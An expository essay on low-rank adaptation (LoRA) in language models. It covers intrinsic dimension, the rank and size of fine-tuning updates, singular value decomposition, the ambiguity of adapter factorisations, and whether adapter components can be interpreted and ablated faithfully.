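# Low-rank adapters and the legibility of LoRA fine-tuning updates

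## What a LoRA update is and what it would mean to read it

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for training a language model further without changing most of its weights. The weights are numbers arranged in large grids called weight matrices. The model represents text as vectors (lists of numbers) and multiplies them by one weight matrix after another. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output.

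People who want a model for a particular job usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little longer on examples of the job. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. The weight update, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned weight matrix minus the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed restricting ΔW to a form that takes very few numbers to write down, mainly to save storage. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, and every new job needs another copy. With LoRA, the part specific to the job took up about 35 megabytes.

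Hu and colleagues also believed LoRA would make it easier to study how fine-tuning turns what a model has already learned into skill at a new task, which nobody understood. Whether it is easier to study with LoRA than with full fine-tuning is much harder to settle than whether LoRA saves memory.

### The formula

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers work on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector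 and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that acts on it or adds to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore usually talk about directions in the stream rather than individual coordinates.

Take one weight matrix W₀ that turns an input of d_in numbers into an output of d_out numbers. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains an addition to it:

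W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and r is small. Multiplying an input x by A gives r numbers, one for each row of A. Multiplying the result by B gives a sum of B's r columns, weighted by those numbers. The layer scales this sum by α/r and adds it to the usual output W₀x. Whatever x is, the update adds a weighted sum of the same r columns, which is what it means for ΔW to have rank at most r.

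Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the model starts out unchanged. The person running the training chooses α, which scales the update. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and left it there. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work favours α = 2r, which makes the scaling factor α/r equal to 2. During training, α behaves much like a learning rate. It hardly matters to someone inspecting a finished adapter, because rescaling ΔW does not change any of its directions.

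A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the full count. For a square matrix of width d, the fraction at rank r is 2r/d. People do use rank 8 in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), for example, mentions earlier experiments that fine-tuned open-weight models at that rank.

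The adapter has only 0.39% as many parameters as the matrix, but it generally changes every weight. The product BA has 16,777,216 entries, and the 65,536 numbers in B and A determine all of them. Even 65,536 numbers are far too many to look through, and this is one matrix out of hundreds. Using the smallest possible rank can still leave many components to interpret. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-one adapter on seven matrices in every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, which gave them 448 separate components, each producing its own number at every token.

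### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, so are the output directions, and the pieces come in order of strength. Take the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1):

- The input (1, 1) comes out as (6, 0). Its length has grown by a factor of about 4.24.
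- The input (1, −1) comes out as (0, 2), longer by a factor of about 1.41.

The stronger of the two pieces maps inputs along (1, 1) to outputs along (1, 0), and the weaker maps inputs along (1, −1) to outputs along (0, 1). Any other input is a combination of those two input directions. Dropping the weaker piece leaves the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), which is the closest rank-one matrix to the original.

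In the 4,096-wide example, the SVD of a full fine-tuning update may have 4,096 pieces of non-zero strength, while that of a rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight. The LoRA update adds nothing to the output for inputs at right angles to all eight input directions, so a reader can be certain that it does nothing along 4,088 of the 4,096 input dimensions. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses this property to look for hidden content in adapters for image generators.

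When r = 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the update contributes α(a·x)b. This is the fixed vector b scaled by α and by a·x, which measures how far the input x points along a. The vector a is usually called the read direction, and b the write direction.

That looks much like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to make one, which is to take the model's average activations (its internal vectors) over texts that show some trait and subtract its average activations over texts that don't.

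A unit inside a model is monosemantic if everything that activates it fits one clear description, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. To judge this, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 contexts that activated a unit most strongly, asked for a description of at most ten words, and had the same model grade whether every example clearly fitted it. This method therefore tests only a unit's strongest activations. A common remedy for polysemantic units is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will be easier to name.

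Ablation means switching a component off, often by setting its output to zero, to see what the model loses. Adapters suit ablation well because switching off the whole adapter restores the original model exactly.

### What "legible" asks for

An engineer who takes apart an unfamiliar machine has to break it into parts, guess what each part does and then test the guesses. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break the study of neural networks down the same way, into decomposition, description and validation. To call a weight update legible is to claim success at all of this, and the claim bundles together five demands:

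- A reader can single out the update's parts.
- Each part has a simple effect.
- A reader can describe that effect in words.
- The description accounts for the behaviour that fine-tuning produced.
- The description leaves out nothing important.

An update can meet one of these and fail the next. A rank-one adapter has exactly one read direction and one write direction, fixed except for their scale and sign, so they are trivial to identify but not necessarily simple. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that a single direction carrying an entire fine-tune must respond to many different things. "Must" seems too strong, since a fine-tune that teaches one narrow habit might need only one narrow direction, but even then we would still have to work out what that direction means.

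A good name can also hide part of the effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a steering vector for "happiness" that also made a model comply with harmful requests. The label was accurate but incomplete, and anyone who relied on it would have missed the compliance, which was the more important effect.

A description can also sound right and explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper collects cases in which standard interpretability methods, including SAEs, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It recommends running the same method on a randomised network for comparison. For an adapter, that would mean checking whether a random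 adapter of the same shape yields equally convincing labels.

Testing whether a part accounts for the behaviour requires an intervention. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports human ratings of how interpretable the parts are, and separately measures how much of the behaviour they carry. The second measurement can be applied to an adapter by switching off all but one part. If the original model scores 20 on a test, the fine-tuned model scores 80, and the model with only that part of the adapter scores 65, the part is 75% faithful, because it recovers 45 of the 60 points gained. Switching off only that part checks for omissions. If the explanation is complete, almost none of the gain should remain.

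The two tests can give conflicting results. If an adapter has two parts, A and B, that can each produce the full behaviour alone, the behaviour remains intact whether a researcher keeps only A or removes only A. The first result suggests that A is the full explanation, and the second suggests that A is irrelevant. Both conclusions are wrong, and a researcher who ran only one of the tests could not tell. Masiak and colleagues require a candidate set of components to pass both.

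Even passing both tests proves little if the set of components is large enough. The whole adapter passes automatically, but it isn't an explanation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) therefore adds a check that every component in an explanation is needed. But *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that an explanation cannot always be faithful, complete and free of surplus parts at once. Some updates may have no short and complete description.

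### From a small update to a readable one

Why look to LoRA for legibility in the first place? Ward and colleagues give the reason plainly. When full fine-tuning teaches a model to reason at length, the weights responsible are many and the differences are spread thinly across them. Training a minimal adapter on the same task forces the difference to be small, and a small difference should be easier to study. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

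1. Fine-tuning needs only a small change to the weights.
2. A low-rank change has parts that a reader can single out.
3. Those parts have simple effects that a reader can name.
4. What the reader finds there explains the new behaviour.
5. What holds for the LoRA update also holds for the full fine-tune it stands in for.

Hu and colleagues based their hypothesis that a small change is enough on research on intrinsic dimension, which studies how few adjustable numbers training needs. They did not expect it to hold for every task. If the new task were in a different language from the one the model had learned, they wrote, retraining the whole model could well work better than LoRA with a small rank r. "Small" could mean that an update has few trained numbers, few directions or little overall size, and only some of these help a reader understand the update.

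When r is larger than 1, it is hard to single out the parts of a LoRA update because many different pairs of B and A multiply to the same ΔW. The particular columns of B and rows of A that training produces therefore have no special status. The SVD gives a fixed decomposition of ΔW, but its components are orthogonal by definition, and the model's own concepts need not be.

Training rewards whatever lowers the error, whether or not the resulting effects are simple and easy to name. Because a LoRA update has only a few directions, this favors using each one for several purposes.

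Even good names for an adapter's directions may not explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The adapter's output passes through the frozen weights of every later layer, and much of what makes the model behave differently may happen there. The reader would then know what triggers the change but not how the model produces it. Also, a label based on what activates a direction describes when the direction is active, which does not necessarily show what it does to the output.

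The last premise could fail even if the others hold, because LoRA and full fine-tuning may reach the same score by changing the weights differently. In LoRA, as He and colleagues show, the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights, has to pass through the current A and B, so each small step can move ΔW only along directions that those matrices allow. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction. LoRA might also leave its own marks on the weights, possibly including the strong new singular vectors that researchers call intruder dimensions. In that case, someone who read the adapter carefully would be reading something that the fully fine-tuned model does not have.

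How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone auditing a model that was itself made with LoRA does not need the last premise, because the adapter is the actual change to the model. Someone who trains an adapter as a stand-in, to learn about a fully fine-tuned model, needs that premise more than any other.

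## Intrinsic dimension, rank and size: three ways an update can be small

The case for interpreting LoRA updates starts from the premise that fine-tuning needs only a small change to the weights. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that count how many numbers a model must adjust to learn a task. This count, called the intrinsic dimension, is low for many tasks and sometimes extremely low. But it is a different quantity from the rank of the update, and neither one determines the update's overall size.

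### Training in a random slice of weight space

A network's D weights form one long vector, θ, and ordinary training can move θ anywhere in a D-dimensional space. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, confined training to a random slice of that space by setting

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights, z is a short vector of d numbers, and P is a random D × d matrix that turns z into a change to all the weights. Li and colleagues froze θ₀ and P and trained only z, which starts at zero. They repeated the training with larger and larger d. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is the smallest d at which training succeeds.

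"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" illustrates the idea with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so from any solution the weights can move in 990 independent directions and still satisfy them all. A random slice of the weight space almost always contains a solution if it has ten dimensions, and almost never does if it has nine. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions.

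Real tasks rarely have exact solutions, so measuring intrinsic dimension requires a threshold for success. When Li and colleagues required the same performance as ordinary training, the measured intrinsic dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as D. They settled on 90% of that performance, and later work writes the resulting dimension as d90.

For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, d90 was about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundancy. The task affects d90 far more. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a network could only memorise 50,000 random answers, d90 rose to about 190,000. For ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, they could establish only that d90 exceeded 500,000.

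A common explanation for the low values is that the loss (the error that training reduces) rises steeply along a few directions in weight space and is nearly flat along the rest, so only the steep directions constrain the solution. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, show that the starting point matters too, so intrinsic dimension is a property of the task and the starting model together. Two problems with the same curvature and the same distance to a solution can need different values of d, depending on how the path to the solution is oriented relative to the steep directions.

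### Two hundred numbers for a language model

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to fine-tuning, with a pre-trained language model's weights as θ₀. Their largest RoBERTa model had about 355 million weights, so a plain random P would have taken up 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000. They instead used a structured random transform, which doesn't require storing the whole matrix. For each model and dataset, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000.

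This model reached 90% of full performance with 207 trained numbers on MRPC, a dataset for the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, which covers the same task for pairs of questions and has about a hundred times as many training examples.

The figure of 207 comes from a variant that takes account of the model's layers. The plain method spreads its random change over the layers in fixed proportions, while the variant gives each layer i a trained scale λᵢ:

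θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

The scales count towards d. With 24 layers and d = 200, for example, 176 numbers remain for z. Using the scales lowered the d required on MRPC, where the plain method needed 322, but made no difference on QQP.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured d90 on six datasets every 10,000 steps. The d90 values kept falling, even though pre-training didn't use those datasets. Larger models also tended to have lower d90, but the evidence is weaker. Training one recipe at many sizes would have cost too much, so they compared existing models that differed in other ways too. The recipe clearly matters, because RoBERTa-Base had a lower d90 on MRPC (896) than the larger BERT-Large (1,037).

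They went on to derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its n training examples:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + O(√(d/n))

This is a counting argument. If each number in z has a fixed precision, the number of possible vectors z is limited, and each gives one fine-tuned model. The fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by luck. For MRPC, with about 3,700 examples, √(d/n) is about 0.24 when d is 207. If d were all 355 million weights, it would be about 310, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. Both figures leave out a constant that may be large. The bound covers only models trained inside the random slice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in any such low-dimensional space.

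The 90% is also easy to misread because it is a share of the full fine-tuning score, not of the improvement from training. On a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50% and full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. A model can meet it with 26.5 of the 35 points that full fine-tuning gains over guessing, or about three quarters.

### Few numbers, few directions, few changed weights

Suppose that z has 200 numbers, and consider one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Each number in z multiplies its own random pattern of 16,777,216 entries, and ΔW is the sum of the 200 scaled patterns. With a plain random P, almost every choice of z gives a ΔW with full rank (4,096) and no zero entries.

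A rank-one LoRA update to the same matrix has one direction but 8,192 adjustable numbers, split between its vectors a and b. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so the update has 8,191 degrees of freedom.

| Change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers trained | Weights changed | Rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 200-dimensional slice | 200 | all 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
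| Rank-one LoRA | 8,192 | generally all | 1 |
| Training the diagonal only | 4,096 | at most 4,096 | up to 4,096 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | up to all | up to 4,096 |

The norm of ΔW, its overall size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It doesn't appear in the table because it can take any value in every row. Multiplying ΔW by a thousand makes the norm a thousand times larger without changing the rank.

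Some LoRA variants can reach a higher rank than ordinary LoRA with the same number of parameters. LoHa, which He and colleagues describe, multiplies two low-rank updates entry by entry. At r = 8, it trains 131,072 parameters for our example matrix and can reach rank 64, whereas ordinary LoRA with that many parameters can reach only rank 16.

Writers on LoRA nevertheless tend to conflate intrinsic dimension with rank. He and colleagues summarise LoRA's founding hypothesis as the claim that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank". *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes the same claim to the intrinsic-dimension research, although those experiments varied the length of z and did not test the rank of ΔW. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension by counting LoRA parameters, on the grounds that random projections are hard to train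 in larger models. This is a reasonable way to compare tasks, but the result may differ from the quantity Li and colleagues measured.

The intrinsic-dimension result made low-rank updates reasonable to try. If a task imposes only a few hundred conditions on the weights, a rank-one update would seem able to meet them easily, since it has 8,191 degrees of freedom per matrix. But the result doesn't guarantee that a good low-rank update exists, because the experiments concern flat slices in random directions, while low-rank matrices form a curved and very particular set. Even if a good low-rank update exists, full fine-tuning may not find it, because nothing in ordinary training favors low rank.

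### The rank of full fine-tuning updates

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, a task on which LoRA scored clearly lower than full fine-tuning. At eight points during training, they computed the SVD of ΔW for each matrix and counted the pieces needed to explain 90% of its variance, meaning 90% of the sum of the squared strengths. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, this count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. It grew with further training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

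This is strong evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning naturally produces low-rank updates. But Biderman and colleagues cautioned that finding a high-rank solution does not rule out low-rank ones, and that rebuilding a weight matrix may take more directions than doing the task. They also measured only long training on code, and thought that ordinary instruction tuning might give lower ranks.

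"Effective rank" refers to several softer measures like theirs, which can give very different answers. For example, an update to our matrix could have one piece of strength 10 and 4,095 pieces of strength 1. Its effective rank is 4,096 if we count every piece at least 1% as strong as the strongest, and 3,677 if we count the pieces needed to explain 90% of the variance. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest, is about 42.

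Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found the same disagreement in real updates. Altaf fully fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on 10,000 instructions and answers, and compared the update with random matrices of the same shapes:

- By the 1% cut-off, the update had 97% of full rank and the random matrices 99.6%.
- By the 90% measure that Biderman and colleagues used, the figures were 54% and 72%.
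- By stable rank, the update came out 4.5 times lower than noise. Its top direction held 4.2% of the variance, against 0.6% for noise.

So the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together account for most of the variance. The 54% also suggests that Biderman and colleagues' finding holds for instruction tuning, at least in a small model.

The few strong directions may not be the meaningful ones. One of Altaf's controls, training on Wikipedia articles with the words in scrambled order, gave the most concentrated update of all, with 9% of the variance in the top direction. A strong direction may reflect word frequencies or some quirk of training, and we can't tell which from its strength alone.

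In reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, the strongest direction does seem to matter. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments on eight models whose weights were all trained this way, keeping only the top rank-one piece of the updates recovered nearly all of the gain in reasoning. Models trained on worked examples needed more pieces. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise finds most of the gain in the rank-one piece, even though the remaining pieces hold almost all of the variance. This fits Biderman and colleagues' suspicion that reconstructing the matrix and doing the task have different requirements.

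### Sparse updates and small updates

An update can also be small if it leaves most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. The updates still had more than 99% of full rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank, as a diagonal matrix does when all its diagonal entries are non-zero.

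Some of that sparsity may come from rounding. The released models store each weight in bf16, a format with only eight significant bits, so a change smaller than half a rounding step is lost. In Altaf's first experiments, which also stored weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. With a more precise format, at most about 0.001% stayed the same. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in bf16. They also retrained just the weights that had changed and got almost the same model back. Reinforcement learning therefore probably does make smaller changes, but some of the weights that seem unchanged may have moved too little for bf16 to record.

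Overall size is even less informative. *GRRR* (2026) compares the singular values (the strengths in the SVD) of whole weight matrices before and after training, and reports a cosine similarity of 0.99993 even for one aggressive round of supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses other measures, including how far the leading directions rotate, and finds pronounced changes under supervised fine-tuning but minimal ones under reinforcement learning. Stable singular values do not mean that training had only a superficial effect. When Altaf added random updates of the same size as real ones, the effective rank of the weights again hardly changed, yet one such update cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 60% to 5%.

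### Reasoning from thirteen numbers

Recent work has pushed the number of trained parameters far below anything in the 2020 experiments. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W like this:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the largest singular values of W and their singular vectors, usually just the top two. Each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Many weight matrices can share the same vᵢ, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

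Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to absorb all the details in the worked examples, including many that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to getting the answer right.

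In a second set of runs, on harder training problems, the untrained model's listed GSM8K score is 88.2%. Training 13 numbers raises it to 91.8%, and full training raises it to 91.7%. The untrained model already meets the d90 standard, so by that measure the task's intrinsic dimension would be zero. The average over six maths benchmarks is more informative. It rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training, so training 13 numbers recovers about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovers about 87%.

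These results are all on maths, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. Even so, the results greatly strengthen the claim that some fine-tuning needs very few trainable parameters. They don't extend it to tasks like training on billions of tokens of code, as Biderman and colleagues did, where the model has much more to learn.

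### Short descriptions that nobody can read

Given the original model and the random matrix P, the vector z completely specifies the fine-tuned model. But z doesn't show what the model learned, just as an ISBN identifies a book without describing its plot. A different P would give a different z for the same task, and no single entry of z stands for anything.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. They prove that it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, even one that mixes all the old coordinates into every new one. Intrinsic dimension therefore cannot be used to determine whether a given set of coordinates is readable.

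Low rank is more useful for interpreting an update. The read and write directions of a rank-one adapter are vectors in the same spaces as the model's own activations, so a researcher can check which tokens activate the adapter and compare what it writes with other known directions. Ward and colleagues' rank-one reasoning adapter can be studied this way despite having far more than 13 parameters. TinyLoRA is also low-rank, but its directions come from the original weight matrix and training only chooses how to mix them, so a researcher who studied those directions would learn mostly about the original model.

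Morris and colleagues suggest that an update of 13 numbers may not have to teach the model to reason. The knowledge may already be in the model, with training changing only its style, for example by making it write longer answers, which is known to help with maths. If so, even a perfect reading of the update might tell us only that it makes the answers longer. To learn how the model then solves the problems, we would have to study the original seven billion weights.

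## Which parts of an adapter can be singled out

The directions of a rank-one adapter are easy to find because there is only one pair of them. Most adapters have a higher rank, and the second premise is that a reader can single out their parts too. But when the rank r is greater than one, ΔW can be written as a sum of r rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The most obvious way is the one stored in the file, which pairs each column of B with the corresponding row of A, but the model would behave the same with any of the others.

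### One update, many factorisations

Take any invertible r × r matrix M, and replace B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA. Then

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = B(M⁻¹M)A = BA

The new adapter gives exactly the same output as the old one for every input, but each row of the new A is a mixture of the old rows, and each column of the new B is a mixture of the old columns. At rank 8, M has 64 entries that we can choose almost freely, and we can choose a different M for every matrix the adapter changes.

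Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that if B and A both have full rank r, any two factorisations of the same ΔW are related by exactly one M. The individual pieces stay the same only if M does no more than reorder them, or multiply a row of A by some number and divide the matching column of B by the same number.

The differences can be enormous. Suppose ΔW is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). We could split it into one piece for each coordinate, but these two pieces also add up to it:

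- the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 0)
- the matrix with rows (0, −100) and (0, 1)

Each has rank one, so this is a valid pair of LoRA components. If a researcher switches off the first component, the adapter is left with an entry of −100, although ΔW had no entry larger than 1. Kim proves that, depending on M, deleting one numbered component can change ΔW by any amount from ΔW's smallest non-zero singular value upwards. The update alone therefore doesn't determine the effect of ablating, say, component 3.

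The same problem affects measures of importance. Kim rewrote the factors of six trained adapters, of ranks 8 and 16, without changing their predictions. This could change which components a gradient-based score marked as expendable.

The particular B and A that training produces might be special, because the factorisation affects training. A gradient step changes ΔW differently when it starts from BM⁻¹ and MA than when it starts from B and A. The trained columns therefore partly reflect the random starting point and the optimiser. These influences may sometimes align the columns with something meaningful, but anyone relying on the columns would have to show that they do.

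Changing M does not change the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of B or the one spanned by the rows of A. Someone inspecting a rank-8 adapter can therefore identify the eight-dimensional space it reads from and the eight-dimensional space it writes to, but the individual directions inside those spaces are arbitrary.

At rank one, M is a single non-zero number, so it can lengthen one vector while shortening the other, or flip the signs of both, but it can't otherwise change their directions. This is a large part of why interpretability researchers like rank-one adapters.

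### A canonical form for adapters

For higher ranks, we can describe ΔW by its singular value decomposition, which depends on B and A only through their product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to give every adapter a standard form. The paper's aim is to find out what an adapter does from its weights alone, since many shared adapters come with little documentation.

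Computing the SVD of a large ΔW directly is wasteful when its rank is 8. Han and colleagues start with a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as Q times R, where Q has columns of length 1 at right angles to one another and R is a small triangular matrix. The procedure is as follows:

1. Decompose both factors: B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get an r × r core, K = R_B R_Aᵀ. The update is now ΔW = Q_B K Q_Aᵀ.
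3. Compute the SVD of the core, K = UΣVᵀ.
4. Multiply back. The columns of Q_B U are the output directions of ΔW, the columns of Q_A V are its input directions, and Σ holds the strengths.

For a rank-8 update to a 4,096-wide matrix, the core is only 8 × 8. In Han and colleagues' timing test, computing the SVD through the core took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD. Replacing B and A with BM⁻¹ and MA changes the intermediate matrices but gives the same result.

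W2T is a transformer trained to predict facts about adapters from these pieces. One test used 10,177 adapters for an image generator, each trained on pictures of one celebrity, and the task was to predict 40 attributes of the person, such as grey hair. Scores are AUROC, the chance that an adapter with the attribute gets a higher rating than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. W2T reached 89.6%, while the best of three ordinary networks that took the raw B and A as input reached 60.7%.

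On 20,000 language-model adapters, each trained on a single short text, W2T scored only 61.3% at predicting the emotions in the text. The raw-factor networks scored close to chance, so W2T did better, but the improvement is too small to be very useful.

Han and colleagues also predicted the test accuracy of adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. W2T was off by 0.32 percentage points on average, and the best raw-factor network by 0.77. This may be easier than it sounds. The learning rates varied by a factor of 60, so the overall size of an update is probably a strong clue to how well it was trained.

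When Han and colleagues fed the flattened raw factors to their model, its performance on the celebrity adapters fell close to that of the raw-factor networks. This change also removed the division into pieces, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ambiguity. Better evidence comes from GLNet, an earlier network whose architecture handles every choice of M without computing an SVD. It scored 89.5% on the celebrity adapters, almost exactly W2T's score. Removing the ambiguity seems to be what matters for these adapters, and the SVD is one way to do it.

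This shows that an adapter's weights contain a good deal of information about its training data. But W2T's predictions are based on all the pieces from all the adapted matrices together, so they could work even if no single piece meant anything by itself.

The standard form is also not quite unique. We can flip the sign of an input direction if we also flip the matching output direction, but this is harmless and easy to fix by convention. Two equally strong pieces are a bigger problem, because we can rotate their input directions together by any angle, rotate their output directions to match, and get another valid SVD. The identity matrix is the extreme case, since any pair of perpendicular directions works.

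Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained adapters, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. The singular directions of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) lie along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.005 rotates those directions by 22.5 degrees. Two training runs could easily produce entries that differ by more than 0.005, and a researcher who compared their singular vectors might conclude that the runs had learned different things.

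### When the unique answer is wrong

Suppose the strengths are well separated, so that the SVD is unique apart from signs. It can still give the wrong parts.

Imagine an adapter that has learned two habits. When the input is legal text, which we detect with a unit vector a₁, it writes a unit vector b₁ that makes the answer formal. When the input is medical text, detected by a₂, it writes b₂, which makes the answer cautious. Let a₁ and a₂ be at right angles. Formality and caution have something in common, so let b₁ and b₂ be 60 degrees apart. The update is

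ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ

To find the SVD, we need the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW. In terms of a₁ and a₂, ΔWᵀΔW is the 2 × 2 matrix of dot products between the write vectors. Its rows are (1, ½) and (½, 1), because the cosine of 60 degrees is ½. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the singular values of ΔW are their square roots.

| Piece | Read direction | Write direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (a₁ + a₂)/√2 | (b₁ + b₂)/√3 | 1.22 |
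| Second | (a₁ − a₂)/√2 | b₁ − b₂ | 0.71 |

Each piece mixes the two habits. The first responds to both legal and medical text and outputs a blend of formality and caution. The second responds positively to legal text and negatively to medical text, and outputs formality minus caution.

A researcher who looked only at the inputs with the highest activations would label the second piece "legal text", which is half right. Keeping only the first piece, as auditors sometimes do to simplify an update, would retain 75% of the squared strength. But the simplified adapter would write (b₁ + b₂)/2 for both legal and medical text, losing the distinction that the original adapter was built on.

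Making one habit stronger helps only partly. If the legal habit is ten times as strong, the first piece nearly matches it, with a read direction about 3 degrees from a₁. But the second piece's write direction must still be orthogonal to the first one's, which puts it about 30 degrees from b₂. The SVD recovers both habits exactly only if their read directions are orthogonal, their write directions are orthogonal, and their strengths differ.

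The two habits and the two SVD pieces add up to the same matrix, so no decomposition of ΔW alone can show which pair the model "really" uses. The extra information could come from the inputs, if legal and medical text rarely occur together, or from an adapter designed so that different parts produce different behaviour.

### Fixing directions during training

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) lets training determine the components. It uses variational training, which learns a probability distribution over the adapter's numbers instead of a single value for each, and so gives every component its own measure of relevance. Adding components in order of relevance recovered the update's squared strength much faster than adding them in random order, and almost as fast as using the SVD's components. This training makes the components stable, but if they resemble the SVD's, they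 will presumably mix our legal and medical habits in the same way.

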